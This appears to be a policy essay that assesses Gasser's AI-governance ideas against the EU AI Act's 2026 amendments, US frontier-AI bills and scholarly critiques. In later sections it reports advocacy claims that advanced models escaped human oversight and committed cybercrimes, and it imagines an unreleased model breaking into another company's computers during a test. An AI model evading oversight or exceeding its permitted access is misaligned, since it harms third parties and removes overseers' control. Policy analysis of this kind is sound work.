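Princeton University Press advertises *Guardrails* with a passage in which Bryson wrote that she had never encountered "so much clarity about the full context of governance". She also found the book short and readable. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer liked its framework, which sets boundaries while leaving room for innovation, but called the book "a dense, complex read" for academics.

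The more serious criticism is that the book offers few answers. Kirkus Reviews warned that readers who want a single model of regulation will be disappointed, and Berkey noted that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger do not provide the ultimate answer. They did not set out to write a detailed blueprint, but principles this general leave most of the difficult work to whoever has to apply them, as the speed chip example shows.

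Bryson nevertheless saw a connection with limits on AI systems. A chatbot's guardrails resemble those in the book in that they push it toward acceptable text but cannot guarantee success. She also thought the book's principles show what is wrong with limits that companies, and sometimes governments, increasingly write into inflexible software.

### Did the essay lead to the book?

Guardrails shares some concerns with Gasser's work in 2017, but this does not show that the book grew out of the essay. In 2017 he asked in Geneva whether people were handing their judgment to machines, and he called for learning systems in the essay. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the book draws on more than two decades of research, and Gasser's co-author had no part in the essay. Neither the center's announcement nor the reviews by Berkey and Kirkus Reviews mention the essay. The kind of learning also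 differs, since the essay's learning systems are legal arrangements that respond to uncertainty about AI, while the book's guardrails should help people learn from any kind of decision.

Gasser's 2024 article in Issues in Science and Technology is closer to the essay. He used "guardrails" there in the common sense of rules about AI itself, and sorted these rules into constraining, enabling and leveling norms. He did not cite the essay, though, and the three functions predate it.

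By 2024, Gasser, Kerstin Vokinger and David Schneider had also used the functions to classify AI bills and regulations from the United States and Europe. They counted a bill more than once if it served more than one function. Of the 437 entries, a little over half (242) were constraining, which is how lawyers have traditionally seen law. Another 102 were leveling and 93 were enabling.

The article also gives more practical advice about learning than the essay's theses do. Gasser recommended "tentative governance", in which institutions can easily update, heavily revise or revoke their rules. He also recommended controlled experiments in which institutions lift certain rules so that developers can test new applications. In an essay for *Foreign Policy* that September, he argued that experimentation is the right strategy as long as regulators can learn from one another, according to the Berkman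 Klein Center's *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (2024).

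## How the essay's advice has fared in AI law, 2018 to 2026

When Gasser published his theses in 2017, hardly any AI law existed to test them on. By March 2024, when he finished the manuscript of *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, legislators in the United States and Europe had proposed several hundred measures. Since then, the European Union has put part of a general AI law into effect and postponed much of the rest. The US Congress has debated rules for the most advanced models but has not passed any.

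### What kinds of rules lawmakers wrote

In the chapter, Gasser sorted AI rules by the constraining, enabling and leveling functions, which he traced to a 2007 text he wrote with Herbert Burkert. His constraining rules include the limits and bans that several American cities have placed on local agencies' use of facial recognition. Enabling rules include research funding and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and with fewer regulatory burdens. Leveling rules include disclosure duties and training programs. He put auditing, oversight and sanctions in a separate group because lawmakers use them to enforce rules of every kind.

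He also cited his study with Vokinger and Schneider, apparently the source of the 437 entries in his 2024 article. The study, a manuscript under review in September 2023, covered measures that lawmakers had proposed, rejected or enacted over seven years. Gasser reported that American measures leaned more towards enabling than European ones.

This finding describes what lawmakers wanted more than what companies had to obey, because the researchers counted failed bills alongside laws in force. A simple count also gives a small research grant the same weight as a ban. In the chapter, Gasser did not give separate figures for the two sides, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was.

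Other comparisons only partly agree. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, a Stanford working paper, uses software to compare the wording of the EU's AI Act with recent American executive orders and finds a profound divergence. But a statute and a presidential order would read differently even if both governments had the same aims. In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) found more common ground among 129 AI regulations from Europe, the United States and Canada, and concluded that transparency was the central mechanism. Transparency is a leveling tool that addresses the information asymmetry Gasser emphasized in 2017.

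None of these studies can show whether the rules work. Gasser admitted that lawmakers "often fly in the dark" when they choose specific instruments. He cited research on China, which had strict rules for generative AI but seemed reluctant to enforce them during a technological race and an economic slump. He therefore wanted lawmakers to include benchmarks, evaluations and experiments in their rules.

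### The AI Act's changing dates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Although it is a general AI law, much of it follows Gasser's advice to look at particular uses. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which have many uses. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added duties for such models before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

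The remaining rules were due to start in stages until August 2027. Legislators changed this schedule through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. These are the current dates, according to the privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026):

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
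|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| New ban on certain AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | none | 2 December 2026 |

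The compliance deadline for the insurer's pricing software would be December 2027 if the software set premiums for life or health insurance. The deadline for the hospital's scanning software would probably be August 2028.

The older bans and the existing duties for general-purpose models still apply despite the amendment, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to expect a general slowdown, because the EU's AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026. Oddly, general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had neglected, now have enforceable rules, while companies that use AI to screen job applicants, which the drafters had in mind from the start, have another year before the Act's high-risk rules apply to them.

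The delay may be only a partial example of a learning system. European Union legislators wrote that experience with the parts already in force can inform the rest, but the experience they cited was mostly administrative. Technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their own arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone, so nobody could know whether they would prevent discrimination or keep useful products off the market.

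The EU legislated first, and companies then had to wait for standards that would explain how to comply. This delay gives some support to Gasser and Almeida's view that standards should come before legislation. However, standards bodies might have had little reason to write the standards without a statute.

The new ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into realistic nude images, is a better example of learning. The Act requires the EU to keep its list of banned practices under review. These apps had spread since the Act was passed, so legislators added the ban less than two years after the Act entered into force. That was quick compared with the three years they had spent on the Act itself, but too late for people who were already victims.

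Legislators also weakened a leveling rule that required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The evidence legislators cited for the change was about the burden on companies, especially small ones. Regulators who receive better evidence about costs than about harms will tend to loosen their rules, even if they sincerely try to learn.

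### Three proposals in Congress

In the United States, the states have been much more active than Congress. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. That December, President Trump issued an executive order under which states could lose federal funding if their AI laws conflict with national policy. Several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, withdrew or narrowed legislation, but the order did not stop the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would apply those three states' approach nationally. States can test rules that Congress might later adopt, although these state laws were too new to provide much evidence.

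Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, one senator was about to propose a "kill switch" for AI, another wanted to ban superintelligence and a third had a safety bill, but there was no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

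On 4 December 2026, three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, were pending and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much control they give the government:

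- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but companies would need approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before a company used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

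The SAFE AI Act also contains an unusual answer to the timing problem. A government body could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Slower development would give regulators time to learn. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the measures would start only after 18 months, so they would not have applied until June 2028 even if Congress had passed the draft on 4 December.

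The White House has acted while Congress waits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that MONITOR's approval rule would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A president can act faster than Congress, but the next president can easily reverse those actions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main American source of enabling rules in Gasser's sense, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

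Gasser's contrast between the US and Europe may also be out of date. American legislators are now considering strong constraints on frontier models, just after the EU postponed some of its own, though the American constraints are still only proposals.

### The case for doing less

Dickinson (2026) would not regret the delay in Congress. In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, he argues that law must not chase technology. He thinks that people have responded to new technologies since the printing press with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, legislators cannot gather all the local and changing information that good rules would require, and large companies, which have more at stake than ordinary voters, can shape the rules in their own favor. He adds that cumbersome procedures then make it hard for agencies to update the rules. He prefers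 the common law, in which judges apply general principles about injuries, contracts and property case by case.

The AI Act provides some evidence for his view, since its drafters did not anticipate general-purpose models and the standards were late. But the EU revised the Act within two years. It also extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, which would do little to help the biggest technology companies keep out competitors.

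The best argument for early binding rules is that courts can act only when someone brings a case, and people don't sue over errors they never learn about. Damages are also a poor remedy when the harm is irreversible or exceeds what the company can pay. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. They argued that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary, and that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

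The letter is advocacy and does not document these incidents. But judges cannot develop the common law through incidents that nobody outside a company knows about. The case for early rules is therefore strongest for rules that produce information, such as reporting duties and audits. It is weaker for detailed rules on how to build a model, because Dickinson's worry about outdated rules fully applies to them.

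Approval rules are somewhere in between. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) supports them as sound policy for dangerous models, but warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A company could release a better model while a regulator was still defending its rules for the previous one. The paper also finds that a scheme to classify dangerous AI research would face a serious free-speech challenge, because the government would be stopping publication in advance.

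Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argued in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) that policymakers focus on AI's harms and neglect to promote its use. She thinks critics too often demand perfection from AI instead of comparing it with human decisions, and overlook the downsides of not using it. She proposed that people should sometimes have a right to an automated decision. She also wanted more complete data sets, because privacy rules can hide information developers need to find discrimination.

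Lobel's complaint fits Gasser's view that law should enable as well as constrain, but she seems to have exaggerated when she wrote that governments "almost exclusively" address risks, since about one in five of Gasser's entries was enabling. But such counts do not measure importance. Gasser used Biden's order as an example of funding, technical assistance and training, while Lobel noted that only a relatively small part of it concerned best practices and research investment.

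The EU has since moved closer to Lobel's position on data. Its 2026 amendment lets more companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

Binding rules can also serve Lobel's purpose, because a compulsory trial would produce the comparison she wants between the scanning software and an unaided radiologist. If trials were voluntary, a maker whose product did badly would have little reason to publish the results. Her argument is stronger against rules that hold machines to a higher standard than people. If the software missed 5% of tumors and radiologists missed 10%, banning it for its errors would harm patients.

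### Models without a fixed use

Gasser's advice to regulate particular techniques in particular uses works well when a developer builds a system for one purpose. For example, an evaluator can give software that reads medical scans a set of scans with known diagnoses and count its errors. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains why generative AI is harder to test. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, so there is no single task to test. Its behavior also changes when a customer adapts it or words a request differently.

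A regulator who wants one rule for all these uses has to rely on properties they share, such as the size of the model or the computing power behind it. Wang and colleagues think these properties are often poor proxies for harm, and that rules based on them end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend regulating uses and impacts, along with the whole chain of companies and conditions that contributes to a risk, so their criticism of existing rules mostly supports Gasser's approach.

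Lawmakers have not settled on one approach. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) finds that China and the United States focus on technologies such as generative AI, while the EU, Canada and Brazil target both technologies and applications. It cites Gasser's work with Almeida and with Palfrey on the resulting risk that different countries' laws will not work well together.

The EU's new ban shows how a rule about one use can apply to the maker of a general-purpose system. A company may not sell an image generator in the EU if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the forbidden images and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The company may still develop the underlying capability. The rule needs no threshold for size or computing power, but legislators must identify the harmful use first.

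### Dangerous frontier models

The essay set "superhuman killer robots" aside, a reasonable choice in 2017 for someone who studied systems already in use. By 2024, Gasser had listed existential risk in a table of governance issues as one of the problems that bans can address, with the AI Act's list of prohibited practices as his example. The example fits poorly because the Act's list covers harmful uses, such as certain kinds of facial recognition, but not a model that escapes its developer's control.

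ARI and the other groups told the Senate that the most advanced systems now pose catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. They cited recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. If such models are already doing harm, they deserve attention even from those who, like Gasser in 2017, put present effects first.

They also expose a gap in regulation by use. If an unreleased model breaks into another company's computers during a test, no hospital, bank or court is using it, so no regulator for those fields is responsible. The SAFE AI Act would fill this gap by requiring tests before internal use. Its resident evaluators would also address information asymmetry, which is most extreme for unreleased models because outsiders may not know they exist.

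However, all three proposals depend on tests, and Wang and colleagues doubt that tests of a general-purpose model can reliably predict what it will do in practice. This problem is less severe when evaluators look for a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, because they know what to test for. But a model that does not show the ability in a test may do so later with better tools or instructions, so a regulator would have to repeat the tests after approving it.
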